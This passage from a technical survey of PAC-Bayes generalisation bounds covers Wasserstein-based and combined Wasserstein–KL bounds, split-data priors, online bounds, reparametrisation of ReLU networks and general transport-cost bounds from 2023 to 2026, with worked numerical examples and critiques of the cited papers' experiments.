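The paper contains no experiments. Its final theorem requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. Haddouche and Guedj leave open whether Wasserstein bounds need covering numbers.

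## Mid-2023: duality applied to the loss itself, and training with the result

Haddouche and Guedj needed a covering argument to show that the generalisation gap has a small Lipschitz constant. Two months later, in *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds*, Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2023) avoided the covering argument by using the gap's worst-case Lipschitz constant instead.

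For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, that slope is 2L whatever the sample, so Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives

Δ_S(Q) ≤ Δ_S(P) + 2L·W1(Q, P)

This step uses none of the failure probability δ, does not depend on the dimension, and works on any space of predictors with a distance. The prior term, Δ_S(P), still has to be bounded. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality already bounds it by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), and Viallard and colleagues get the same bound by a different method. For unbounded losses they use supermartingales.

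### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities M₀, M₁, M₂, … in which the expected next value, given everything seen so far, is never above the current value. A casino gambler's fortune is an example. Suppose the fortune starts at 1 and never goes below zero. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is at least 1/δ at one given time is at most δ. Ville's inequality (1939) gives the same bound for the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ.

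*SCARCE* (2026) contains a short proof. Suppose the gambler stops playing once their fortune reaches 1/δ. Stopping cannot turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected fortune at any time N is still at most 1. This expectation is also at least 1/δ times the probability that the gambler has stopped by then, so the probability is at most δ. Letting N grow gives the result.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, made this into a general method. They find a supermartingale for each predictor, average it over the prior, change measure with the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, and then apply Ville's inequality instead of Markov's. Their bounds hold at all sample sizes at once, so a learner can keep checking the bound and stop collecting data when it is low enough. Viallard and colleagues use the same supermartingales but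 use duality for the change of measure.

### The proof for non-negative losses

Let the loss be non-negative, let v(h) be the mean of ℓ(h, z)² over new examples, and assume that the average of v under P is at most 1. Fix λ > 0. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0,

E_z[exp(−λℓ(h, z))] ≤ 1 − λR(h) + λ²v(h)/2 ≤ exp(−λR(h) + λ²v(h)/2)

Now reveal the examples one by one, and let M_t(h) be the product over the first t of them of

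exp( λ(R(h) − ℓ(h, z_j)) − λ²v(h)/2 )

Each new factor has mean at most 1, so M_t(h) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. Its average over P is one as well, because P does not depend on the data. By Ville's inequality, E_P[M_n] is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

λn·Δ_S(P) − (λ²n/2)·E_P[v] ≤ ln(1/δ)

Setting λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) and adding the duality step yields the theorem for a single prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

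Δ_S(Q) ≤ 2L·W1(Q, P) + √( 2 ln(1/δ)/n )

Because λ depends on n, the result holds at only one sample size, as Viallard and colleagues acknowledge. Markov's inequality at time n would therefore have been enough in place of Ville's.

The result is nevertheless more general, because its assumptions allow a case that Haddouche and Guedj's excluded. The loss |h − z| on the real line satisfies them for a suitable prior if z has a small enough second moment, even if its exponential moments are infinite. As with KL, a heavy upper tail is not a problem, because the gap of a non-negative loss cannot exceed R(h). For losses that can be negative, a second theorem replaces the bound on v with the observed and true variances of the loss under the prior.

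When Chugg and colleagues apply Donsker-Varadhan to the same supermartingale, the average of v under Q appears on the right-hand side, so they need to control the second moment for every posterior of interest. With duality, controlling it under the prior is enough, because the Lipschitz assumption limits how fast the loss can grow away from the prior.

### A term that does not shrink

In the running example, L is 1 and W1(Q, P) is at least 3.2, so the distance term is at least 6.4, even though the gap being bounded cannot exceed 1. More data would not help, because n appears only in the other term, which is already 0.012.

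Matching the 0.050 from KL would require a W1 below 0.019. Draws from the posterior lie at an average distance of 0.031 from the trained parameters w, so even a prior with all its mass on w would be too far away and would give 0.074.

For a finite class, Viallard and colleagues replace 2L with a slope that holds for all pairs of predictors with high probability and, unlike 2L, falls like 1/√n. The result is the linear bound derived earlier for finite classes, with a larger constant in the second term.

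### Priors trained on part of the data

Their general remedy is to bring the prior closer to the posterior. They split the sample into K parts S₁, …, S_K and give each part its own prior Pᵢ, which may depend on all the data except Sᵢ. From the point of view of Sᵢ, that prior was fixed in advance. The one-prior theorem applies to each part with δ/K in place of δ, and the gap on the whole sample is the average of the gaps on the parts. If the parts have equal size, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

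Δ_S(Q) ≤ (2L/K)·( W1(Q, P₁) + … + W1(Q, P_K) ) + √( 2K ln(K/δ)/n )

For a loss between 0 and 1, the last term is half as large.

With a larger K, each prior depends on more of the data, which should bring it nearer to Q. But each part then has only n/K examples for checking its prior, so the last term grows. For example, suppose a learner outputs the average of n data points in ten dimensions, each coordinate has variance 1, and Pᵢ is the Dirac distribution at the average without part Sᵢ. The root-mean-square distance between the two averages is √(10/((K − 1)n)). With L = 1, a loss between 0 and 1, and the usual n and δ, the bound is as follows.

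| K | Distance term | Last term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.195 | 0.201 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Viallard and colleagues suggest K = √n, which is 100 here, as a compromise. The last term then falls only as n^(−1/4), up to a logarithm. At K = n, where every part is a single example, it does not fall.

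Part of this penalty is avoidable. When the parts are equal and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the exponential of the average prior-side gap is at most the average of the exponentials. A single application of Markov's inequality therefore covers all the parts, and ln(K/δ) becomes ln(1/δ). For K = 20, this lowers the last term from 0.077 to 0.055.

The averaging learner is also unusually stable. For other learners, the theorem gives no rate at which the distances shrink. Viallard and colleagues argue only that the distances tend to zero as n grows for a Gibbs posterior with a fixed λ, on a compact space and with a bounded loss. A simple alternative is to train a predictor on only 5,000 of the examples and test it on the other 5,000, which gives 0.017 and requires no Lipschitz assumption.

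### Examples that arrive one at a time

In online learning, examples arrive in sequence and the learner updates after each one. The examples need not be independent. Let Pᵢ depend only on the examples before the i-th, and let Qᵢ be the distribution after the i-th update. For a non-negative loss whose second moment under each Pᵢ, given the past, is at most 1, Viallard and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all sequences of Qᵢ at once,

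average over i of E_{Qᵢ}[ E[ℓ(h, zᵢ) | past] − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ] ≤ (2L/n)·( W1(Q₁, P₁) + … + W1(Q_n, P_n) ) + √( 2 ln(1/δ)/n )

K does not appear, although there are now n priors. Each example adds one factor to a single supermartingale, so no union bound is needed.

If every Qᵢ is a Dirac distribution at hᵢ and every Pᵢ is one at hᵢ₋₁, the sum of distances is the path length ‖h₁ − h₀‖ + … + ‖h_n − h_{n−1}‖. The paper's setting rules out Dirac priors that move, because it requires one fixed distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to every Pᵢ, but the proof does not need this condition. The bound is useful only if the path length grows more slowly than n. Steps of size c/√i add up to about 2c√n and contribute about 4Lc/√n to the bound, whereas steps of constant size c contribute 2Lc however large n is.

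The path length arises because hᵢ is scored on an example it has already learned from. If the learner instead scores h_{i−1} on the i-th example, before the update, then Qᵢ = Pᵢ and the distance term is zero.

For independent examples, setting every Qᵢ equal to the same Q turns the theorem's left-hand side into Δ_S(Q). This gives an ordinary bound for a fixed sample, with priors that each use only the earlier data, although the paper does not draw this consequence. The early priors are poor because they use little data. For the averaging learner this bound is about 0.12, so splitting into five parts is better.

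### What Dirac posteriors imply

Because W1 stays finite for Dirac distributions, Viallard and colleagues can put such distributions at h and at h₁, …, h_K into their theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1 and equal parts, they obtain with probability at least 1 − δ, for every predictor h at once,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + (2L/K)·( ‖h − h₁‖ + … + ‖h − h_K‖ ) + √( K ln(K/δ)/2n )

They present this as a uniform-convergence bound that no KL-based proof could have given. But any bound that holds for all Q simultaneously and stays finite on Dirac distributions is a uniform-convergence bound, so the worst gap in the class limits how small it can be.

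A small example shows how strict this limit is. One predictor, the hub, has loss 1 on every example. Many outer predictors lie at distance 1 from the hub and 2 from one another. On each example, each outer predictor has loss 2 with probability 0.99 and loss 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. The Lipschitz constant is 1. If there are far more than 100ⁿ outer predictors, some of them almost certainly have loss 0 on all n training examples, and their generalisation gap is 1.98. With the prior at the hub, the distance term is 2L·W1 = 2. So without further assumptions the factor 2L is the best possible, however large the sample. A factor that shrinks with n needs a further assumption, such as the limited dimension in the covering argument.

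This limit does not apply to KL bounds, because they are infinite, and so vacuous, for a Dirac posterior under a continuous prior. On a finite class the divergence is finite but can still be large enough to make the bound vacuous. KL bounds can therefore be small for broad posteriors even where uniform convergence fails, as with Seldin's birthday tables.

Uniform convergence also fails outside artificial classes. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, study a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and many more than n noise coordinates. After one step of gradient descent, its test error is tiny. Yet it misclassifies every example in a second dataset, which they make by reversing the sign of the noise in the training set. This second dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A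 two-sided uniform-convergence bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1, even if it covers only the predictors that training produces.

This argument applies to the duality bound with a fixed prior, because for bounded losses the same proof also bounds −Δ_S. It does not apply when the prior is trained on part of the data, since the bound for a given predictor then changes with the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter show that KL-based PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

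They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one example per update, and measured distances that matter directly for the split-data priors. The distance between initial and trained weights grew at least like n^0.4, and the distance between two networks trained on independent samples from the same starting point behaved similarly. This is a problem for K = 2, because h₁ and h₂ share no training examples, and by the triangle inequality the average distance from any h to the two is at least half the distance between them. With many parts, the priors share most of their data, and the measurements do not cover that case.

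### Training with the distance as a penalty

Amit and colleagues had suggested that Wasserstein bounds would be easier to minimise than KL bounds, because the gradients vary less. Viallard and colleagues were the first to build a PAC-Bayes training method on one. It first trains K predictors h₁, …, h_K, each without its own part of the data. It then trains the final predictor h to minimise

R_S(h) + (ε/K)·( ‖h − h₁‖ + … + ‖h − h_K‖ )

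with a smooth-enough margin loss in place of the zero-one loss. They tested it on 13 classification datasets, using half of each for training and half for testing, with K = 0.2√n. The models were linear classifiers and networks with two hidden layers of 600 units. The baseline minimised the empirical risk alone. These are some of the test errors:

| Model and dataset | ε = 1/n | ε = 1/√n | No penalty |
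|---|---|---|---|
| Network, MNIST | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| Network, FashionMNIST | 0.163 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| Network, Tictactoe | 0.301 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Linear, Nursery | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
| Linear, MNIST | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| Linear, Yeast | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.427 |

Viallard and colleagues count improvements on 11 datasets for linear models and 9 for networks. Each total includes two ties and uses, for every dataset, whichever of the two values of ε did better on the test data. With ε fixed at 1/√n, each kind of model has seven wins, two ties and four losses.

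Neither value of ε comes from the theorem, which puts a weight of 2L on the average distance. With the L = 1/2 that Viallard and colleagues chose by hand, that weight is 1. On MNIST, with 35,000 training examples, they used weights about 190 and 35,000 times smaller. Their lemma for linear models proves a Lipschitz constant of 2, not 1/2, and their lemma for networks proves only that some constant exists if the network's weights are bounded. They report no value of the bound for any trained model, so the experiments provide evidence about a penalty on distance but not about whether the guarantee is tight.

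These results are weak evidence even for the penalty. With a network on MNIST, the best result is 0.094, which hardly differs from 0.095 with ordinary weight decay or 0.096 with a single prior at the random starting point. Split-data priors matter more on Sensorless, where both of those alternatives fail with an error of 0.911. The full method reaches 0.079 there, but training with no penalty gives 0.078.

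Viallard and colleagues report one result per setting and mention no repeated runs or error bars. Some of the variation looks like chance. For linear models on Satimage with ε = 1/n, the test error is between 0.200 and 0.216 at five values of K and 0.773 at the sixth.

The online method penalises the distance from the previous predictor and is designed to keep each step below length 1. For networks, it beats online gradient descent on nine of the 13 datasets, ties on two and loses on two. Its wins include MNIST (0.265 against 0.521), and its clearest loss is on Sensorless (0.910 against 0.633). For linear models, it wins on only five datasets. However, it takes ten gradient steps per example while online gradient descent takes one, and Viallard and colleagues suspect that online gradient descent underfits. A fair test of the penalty would give both methods the same number of steps per example.

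## 2024 and 2025: bounds that combine Wasserstein distance and KL divergence

For the deterministic predictor w of the running example, the KL bound is infinite and the duality bound with slope 2L is about 6.5. Adding a little noise to w makes the KL divergence finite and moves the predictor only a short distance. A proof can therefore pass from Q to P in two steps and use a different inequality for each.

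### Two steps from Q to P

Let f have Lipschitz constant L, and let η be any distribution over predictors. Duality covers the step from Q to η, and the Donsker-Varadhan inequality covers the step from η to P:

E_Q[f] ≤ L·W1(Q, η) + E_η[f]

E_η[f] ≤ KL(η‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]

Together they give

E_Q[f] ≤ L·W1(Q, η) + KL(η‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]

With η = Q this is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, and with η = P it is duality followed by Jensen's inequality. Only η has to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, so Q may be a Dirac distribution.

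For the generalisation gap one can simply add two earlier results. Maurer's bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it holds for η even if η depends on the sample. Duality with slope 2L then covers the step from Q to η. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all η at once,

Δ_S(Q) ≤ 2L·W1(Q, η) + √( (KL(η‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

In the running example, let Q be the Dirac distribution at w and let η be N(w, 0.01²I). W1(Q, η) is the average length of the noise, 0.031, so the transport part of the bound is 0.062. The KL part is 0.050, as before, and the total is 0.112. Other noise widths divide the total differently:

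| Width of η | Transport part | KL(η‖P) | KL part | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.617 | 18.6 | 0.037 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 41.6 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 64.6 | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 87.6 | 0.069 | 0.070 |

The transport part is proportional to the width of the noise, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the width. Making the noise very narrow therefore adds little to the KL divergence. The bound is smallest, at 0.066, when the width is about 0.0007.

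The width 0.01 is 1/√n. At that width the transport part is about 2L√(d/n), and KL(η‖P) is roughly (d/2)·ln n, so the whole bound is of order √(d·ln n/n). The bound can now shrink despite the factor 2L, because the learner can move η closer to Q as the sample grows.

Uniform convergence over a ball has the same rate for much the same reason, with the covering radius ε in place of the width of η. For the unit ball, the covering bound is 0.072 with ε = 1/n and 0.064 at the best radius, about 0.002. For a single predictor, the combined bound does not improve on the covering bound. But it needs no ball, and it falls to 0.050 if Q is the noisy posterior of the running example and to 0.020 if Q = P.

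### The best intermediate distribution

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2020), in *(f,Γ)-Divergences*, had already studied the smallest value that the two distance terms can take. They start from the convex function φ of an f-divergence, its conjugate φ*, and a class Γ of bounded test functions, and define

D(Q‖P) = largest value of E_Q[g] − Λ(g) over all g in Γ

Λ(g) = smallest value of ν + E_P[φ*(g − ν)] over all numbers ν

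For φ(a) = a ln a, Λ(g) is ln E_P[e^g]. The definition is then the variational formula for KL divergence with a restricted choice of g. If Γ contains all bounded functions, the result is the KL divergence itself. If it contains only those with Lipschitz constant L, Birrell and colleagues prove under suitable conditions that

D(Q‖P) = smallest value of L·W1(Q, η) + KL(η‖P) over all η

and that some η attains it. They describe this as a two-stage process, in which one first redistributes the mass of P to form η and then transports it to Q. Since η may be Q or P, the divergence is never larger than KL(Q‖P) or L·W1(Q, P). Their own application was to generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce artificial data such as images. They wanted a divergence that stays finite without absolute continuity and copes with heavy tails.

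For a Dirac distribution at w, the best η has an explicit form. W1(Q, η) is then the average of ‖h − w‖ under η, so the task is to minimise E_η[L‖h − w‖] + KL(η‖P). This is the free-energy problem again. Its solution is P reweighted by exp(−L‖h − w‖), and the minimum is

D(Q‖P) = −ln E_P[ exp(−L‖h − w‖) ]

In a linear bound with λ = 2,000, the function f is 2,000·Δ_S, whose slope is at most 4,000 in the running example. Substituting 4,000 for L in the formula gives 76.6. The best Gaussian η gives 76.7, so restricting η to Gaussians makes almost no difference. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.065.

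### Miyaguchi's transportation bound

The transport part above still uses the worst-case slope 2L, although the gap usually changes much more slowly. *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (Miyaguchi, 2019) had already dealt with this by replacing the single jump from η to Q with a continuous movement. The idea comes from chaining, a refinement of the covering argument that approaches a predictor through a sequence of increasingly fine grids. Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Bousquet had combined chaining with PAC-Bayes bounds in 2007, but their chains had to start at one fixed predictor.

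Let the posterior Q_t move with time t. Miyaguchi proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all such movements at once, Δ_S(Q_t) grows at a rate of at most

2V_t·√( (KL(Q_t‖P) + ln(1/δ) + c(n)) / n ) + 2L′·W_t/√n

Here W_t is the speed of the movement in the W2 distance. V_t is the root-mean-square rate at which the difference R(h) − ℓ(h, z) changes during this movement, and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of that difference, which is at most 2L. V_t never exceeds L′·W_t. The term c(n) grows like ln ln n and is 5.9 for n = 10,000.

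When Q_t shrinks to a point, KL(Q_t‖P) goes to infinity, but slowly enough that the total amount the movement adds to the bound stays finite. In the running example, shrinking N(w, 0.01²I) to the single predictor w adds at most 0.011, even with V_t at its upper limit. Using duality for the same step adds 0.062. If the noise has width 0.005 instead, the complete bound on the gap is 0.059, which is lower than the best values from the simple combination and from the covering argument. Along a path of bounded length, Miyaguchi's bound is of order √(d/n), without the factor ln n under the root.

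The theorem requires a loss that is differentiable in the parameters, and it is harder to evaluate, because one has to choose a path and integrate along it. Miyaguchi applied it to neural networks with k layers of m units each. Up to logarithms, the cost of removing the noise is

R·(‖w‖/s)·√(mk²/n)

where s is the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector) and R is proportional to the product of those norms. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had obtained the same rate in 2018, but needed a margin assumption to remove the noise. Miyaguchi needs only a loss that is Lipschitz in the network's output, and concludes that randomness is not essential to this guarantee. The paper gives no values for trained networks.

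### The 2024 bounds

Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Generalisation Bounds via Interpolation*, brought the (f,Γ)-divergence into PAC-Bayes proofs. Their main theorem uses the squared gap. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the function Δ_S² has Lipschitz constant at most K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and η at once,

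Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( K·W1(Q, η) + (KL(η‖P) + ln(4√n/δ)) / 2n )

The proof applies the combined inequality to 2nΔ_S² and bounds the exponential moment as Maurer did. Setting η = Q recovers Maurer's bound with an extra ln 2, and setting η = P gives a bound of the type Amit and colleagues proved. Miyaguchi's theorem also contains both a KL divergence and a Wasserstein distance, although Viallard and colleagues believe their PAC-Bayes bound is the first to do so.

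With the worst-case constant K = 4L, the bound for the deterministic predictor w is 0.36 at noise width η = 0.01. Because of the square root, even a short distance adds a lot to the bound, which reaches its minimum of 0.076 only when η is about 0.00004. The linear version, which Viallard and colleagues put in an appendix with a fixed λ, avoids this problem. Another variant in the appendix suits predictors that fit the sample well. If w has zero empirical risk, this variant bounds the expected risk by 0.020 at η = 0.0001.

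An intermediate distribution also helps when Q has heavy tails. If Q is a Student distribution with two degrees of freedom, its variance is infinite, so its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite even though Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. Viallard and colleagues let η be the Gaussian with the same centre and scale as Q, and couple the two by building both from the same Gaussian draw. In the running example with scale 0.01, this coupling gives W1(Q, η) ≤ 0.029, and the linear bound is 0.109.

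They use the same method for a model of stochastic gradient descent with heavy-tailed noise. Q is the model's long-run distribution, and η is the long-run distribution under Gaussian noise. Other authors had already bounded the Wasserstein distance between Q and η, and the KL divergence from η to suitable priors.

The paper also gives bounds with the squared Hellinger distance and the reverse KL divergence, but in these the divergence is not divided by n. For a linear model on MNIST with a test loss of 0.033, the Hellinger bound is 2.056. In a similar bound with total variation, Viallard and colleagues set the distance between any two distinct predictors to 1. Choosing η = P then gives a uniform-convergence bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in the class can match random signs.

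### Estimating the slope

A smaller K than 4L requires knowledge of the slope of the gap. Viallard and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, Δ_S has a Lipschitz constant of at most

2·ρ + 3L·√( 2 ln(4/δ)/n )

Here ρ is the largest value, over all pairs of predictors h and h′, of

(1/n) · sum over i of ε_i·( ℓ(h′, z_i) − ℓ(h, z_i) ) / ‖h − h′‖

and the ε_i are random signs drawn once. No covering argument is necessary and the dimension does not appear explicitly. However, ρ is still a supremum over the class, and it need not shrink with n. In the earlier example of a loss on infinitely many ever-shorter pieces, there is always a piece whose signs match the ε_i on all n examples, so ρ is 1.

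### Experiments with deterministic predictors

Viallard and colleagues trained linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer on five datasets by minimising empirical risk plus bound, choosing η along with Q. Their loss is a margin loss averaged over the classes. A model that gives every class the same score has a loss of 0.9 with ten classes and 0.5 with two. For deterministic predictors, some of the results were:

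| Model and dataset | Combined: test loss | Combined: bound | W1 only: test loss | W1 only: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 0.077 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 1.078 |
| Linear, Phishing | 0.085 | 0.225 | 0.497 | 0.569 |
| Linear, Yeast | 0.353 | 0.566 | 0.504 | 1.203 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.111 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 2.414 |
| Network, FashionMNIST | 0.162 | 0.683 | 0.884 | 3.537 |
| Network, Yeast | 0.335 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 2.469 |

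The combined bound and its test loss are lower in every row and on the datasets not shown here. Minimising the W1 bound alone barely trained some models. On Phishing, which has two classes, the linear model ended with a test loss of 0.497, close to random guessing.

With Gaussian posteriors, the freedom to choose η did not improve the bound. The chosen η was almost equal to Q, and the combined bound was slightly above Maurer's for all five linear models. The networks performed much worse with noise than without it. On MNIST, the noisy network trained with Maurer's bound had a test loss of 0.623 and a bound of 1.105. About 0.09 of that bound accounts for estimating the empirical risk from 1,000 random draws, an allowance that a deterministic predictor does not need.

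These values are not strict guarantees, however. The margin loss can exceed 1, which the theorem does not allow. The theorem uses the slope of Δ_S², which can be twice the slope of Δ_S, but the paper does not mention this factor. Viallard and colleagues estimate ρ by a gradient search, which may miss the steepest pair. For networks, the lemma that supplies L assumes that the weight matrices have Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) at most 1, but with the stated initialisation and ten classes, the last layer's norm starts at about 3.

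With a prior trained on a quarter of the data, the bound for the linear model on MNIST fell to 0.068, with a test loss of 0.038. Both distance terms were zero to three decimals, so the final model had hardly moved from the prior, and the bound is close to the one obtained by testing the prior's model on the remaining data. For networks, the bound on MNIST fell to 0.238, but the paper has no usable W1 result to compare it with, because the W1 results in its table match those for the untrained prior digit for digit.

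### Removing redundant parameters

All these distances compare parameters, but different parameters can describe the same predictor. For example, the smallest ReLU network has one hidden unit and computes w₂·max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by a positive number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves this function unchanged.

But the KL divergence can change greatly. Let P be the standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and let Q be a Gaussian centred at (10, 0.1) with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. Then KL(Q‖P) is 58.2. Rescaling the draws from Q with c = 0.1 centres the distribution near (1, 1) and reduces the divergence to 9.2, without changing the function each draw computes.

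Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove the redundancy with a map ψ from parameters to new coordinates that still determine the predictor. For the small network, the coordinates are the product w₁w₂ and the signs of the two weights. Larger networks have one such product for each path from input to output. Let ψQ and ψP be the distributions of ψ(h) when h comes from Q and P. The data-processing inequality states that

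KL(ψQ‖ψP) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

This follows from the variational formula for KL divergence. The right-hand side is the largest value of E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f] over all functions f of the parameters, and the left-hand side is the largest value over functions that depend on the parameters only through ψ. The generalisation gap is one of these narrower functions, so the PAC-Bayes proof still holds with the smaller divergence, and the resulting bound is at least as tight.

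KL(ψQ‖ψP) is usually too hard to compute because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are dependent. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore minimise KL(Q‖P) over fixed rescalings of the hidden units. The minimum lies between KL(ψQ‖ψP) and the original divergence. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors. Their algorithm adjusts one factor at a time using an explicit formula and provably converges to the minimum.

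They tested it on MNIST networks with between 25,000 and 1.5 million parameters, and on a network with 5.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The KL term typically shrank by a factor of four and the bound by about half, as the square root in the bound would suggest. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below it. This is a real gain, but a bound below 1 is a modest standard when the MNIST networks misclassified only 2% to 4% of the test images.

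### Why Wasserstein bounds can get worse

There is no such inequality for W1. Applying the same invertible map to Q and P leaves their KL divergence unchanged but can increase or decrease W1. Rouchouse and colleagues give an example with two deterministic versions of the small network, at (3, 3) and (0, 0). The distance between them, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, is 6 in the weights and 11 in the new coordinates, with 9 from the product and 2 from the signs. For (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the distance falls from 19.8 to zero because both compute the same function.

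Changing coordinates also changes the Lipschitz constant, and the bound depends on the product of this constant and the distance. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1. For weights between 0 and 3, the output has Lipschitz constant 3 in the weights but only 1 in the new coordinates. The product for (3, 3) and (0, 0) therefore falls from 18 to 11, even though the distance increases from 6 to 11. For (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0), with weights between 0 and 0.3, the product rises from 0.18 to 2.09, almost entirely because of the signs.

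The change of coordinates could help more in deep networks. The usual Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights is a product over the layers and can grow exponentially with depth, while the known constants for the path coordinates are smaller. However, these smaller constants hold only while no weight changes sign, and a Gaussian prior centred at zero allows every weight to be positive or negative. Rouchouse and colleagues state the Wasserstein version only informally, for a Q and P whose weights have the same signs, and their experiments use only KL divergence.

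## 2026: general transport costs and a direct comparison with KL

In October 2026, Beck and colleagues extended the template that Amit and colleagues had used for W1 to almost any transport cost, and compared the resulting bounds with McAllester's KL bound in experiments.

Let c(h, h′) ≥ 0 be the cost of moving a unit of mass from h to h′, and let OT_c(Q, P) be the least average cost over all couplings of Q and P. The cost ‖h − h′‖ gives W1, its p-th power gives Wp(Q, P)^p, and a flat charge of 1 for every move gives total variation. Suppose that for some constant C_n and all pairs of predictors

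Δ_S(h)² − Δ_S(h′)² ≤ C_n·c(h, h′)

For a loss between 0 and 1, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once, that

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( C_n·OT_c(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) )

The proof is McAllester's with one step changed. Kantorovich duality, applied to Δ_S²/C_n, gives

E_Q[Δ_S²] ≤ E_P[Δ_S²] + C_n·OT_c(Q, P)

and this takes the place of the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. As with the surrogate of Haddouche and Guedj, the easy half of duality is enough.

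The theorem requires the condition to hold on almost every sample. A constant that holds even for the most misleading samples usually does not shrink as n grows, so in the applications the condition holds only with high probability, and half of δ covers the probability that it fails.

### Why a distance is enough

Beck and colleagues argue that a transport bound can use a cost directly, whereas an integral probability metric needs a class of test functions. The difference is smaller than it sounds. Let ĉ(h, h′) be the cheapest way of getting from h to h′ when any number of intermediate stops is allowed. Adding up the condition on Δ_S² over the legs of such a trip gives

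Δ_S(h)² − Δ_S(h′)² ≤ C_n·ĉ(h, h′)

with the same C_n. Since ĉ is never larger than c, the bound with ĉ is at least as good. But ĉ satisfies the triangle inequality, and if c is symmetric it is an ordinary distance, except that different predictors may be at distance zero. The transport cost is then W1 for that distance, which is an integral probability metric. So for a symmetric cost, a W1 bound of the 2022 type, with a suitable distance, always does at least as well as the new theorem. What remains open is which distance to use.

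### Concave costs and linear regression

One family of transport costs consists of concave functions φ of the distance, such as √r, ln(1 + r) or 1 − e^(−r). Under these functions, the cost per unit of length falls as the move gets longer. Each φ(‖h − h′‖) is already a distance, so going through intermediate points never lowers the total cost.

For linear regression with bounded data and parameters in a ball of radius B, Beck and colleagues prove that C_n is of order 1/n. They show that the gap and its slope are both of order 1/√n, as Amit and colleagues had done, and multiply the two. To pass from the plain distance to φ they use the fact that a concave function lies above its chords:

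r ≤ (2B/φ(2B))·φ(r) for every r up to 2B

This step can only lose. Averaging it over the best plan for φ shows that W1(Q, P) is at most 2B/φ(2B) times the concave transport cost, so among all the bounds in the theorem the one for φ(r) = r is the smallest. Take the earlier regression example, with all lengths at most 1 and the loss (⟨w, x⟩ − y)²/4, and let P and Q be single predictors a distance 1 apart. The bound on the gap is 0.066 with the plain distance, 0.077 with √r and 0.078 with 1 − e^(−r). The linear bound derived earlier gives 0.051, and uniform convergence over the ball gives 0.041. (These figures restore a factor of 2 in front of ln(12/δ), which is in the paper's lemma but missing from its theorem.)

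### Total variation and Rademacher complexity

With the flat cost, the theorem reduces to the total-variation bound of Amit and colleagues, which needs only a uniform-convergence bound u on |Δ_S|. Beck and colleagues obtain u from the Rademacher complexity of the losses,

𝓡_n = expected value of the largest (1/n)·(ε₁ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ε_nℓ(h, z_n)) over all h

where the ε_i are independent fair signs and the expectation is over both signs and examples. The complexity is zero for a single predictor. It is 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of zero-one losses on the sample, because for any signs some predictor then errs exactly where the sign is positive. The value to use in the total-variation bound is

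u = 2𝓡_n + √( ln(4/δ)/2n )

For 1,000 predictors, 𝓡_n is at most √(ln 1000/2n) = 0.019 by a standard lemma, so u is 0.052. If Q and P do not overlap, the bound on the gap is 0.058, compared with 0.022 from the plain union bound. The advantage of 𝓡_n is that it also applies to infinite classes, where a count of predictors is useless, and can be small for the data distribution at hand.

### The Wp theorem

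Beck and colleagues say that W1 was the only transport distance with provable guarantees before their work, and they present their bounds for Wp with p > 1 as new. This overlooks Lugosi and Neu's W2 bounds, which have included a high-probability bound since 2023. Also, W1 is never larger than Wp, so any of the earlier W1 bounds still holds with Wp in place of W1.

The new theorem does something else. It assumes that for some G the loss satisfies

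|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)| ≤ G·‖h − h′‖^p

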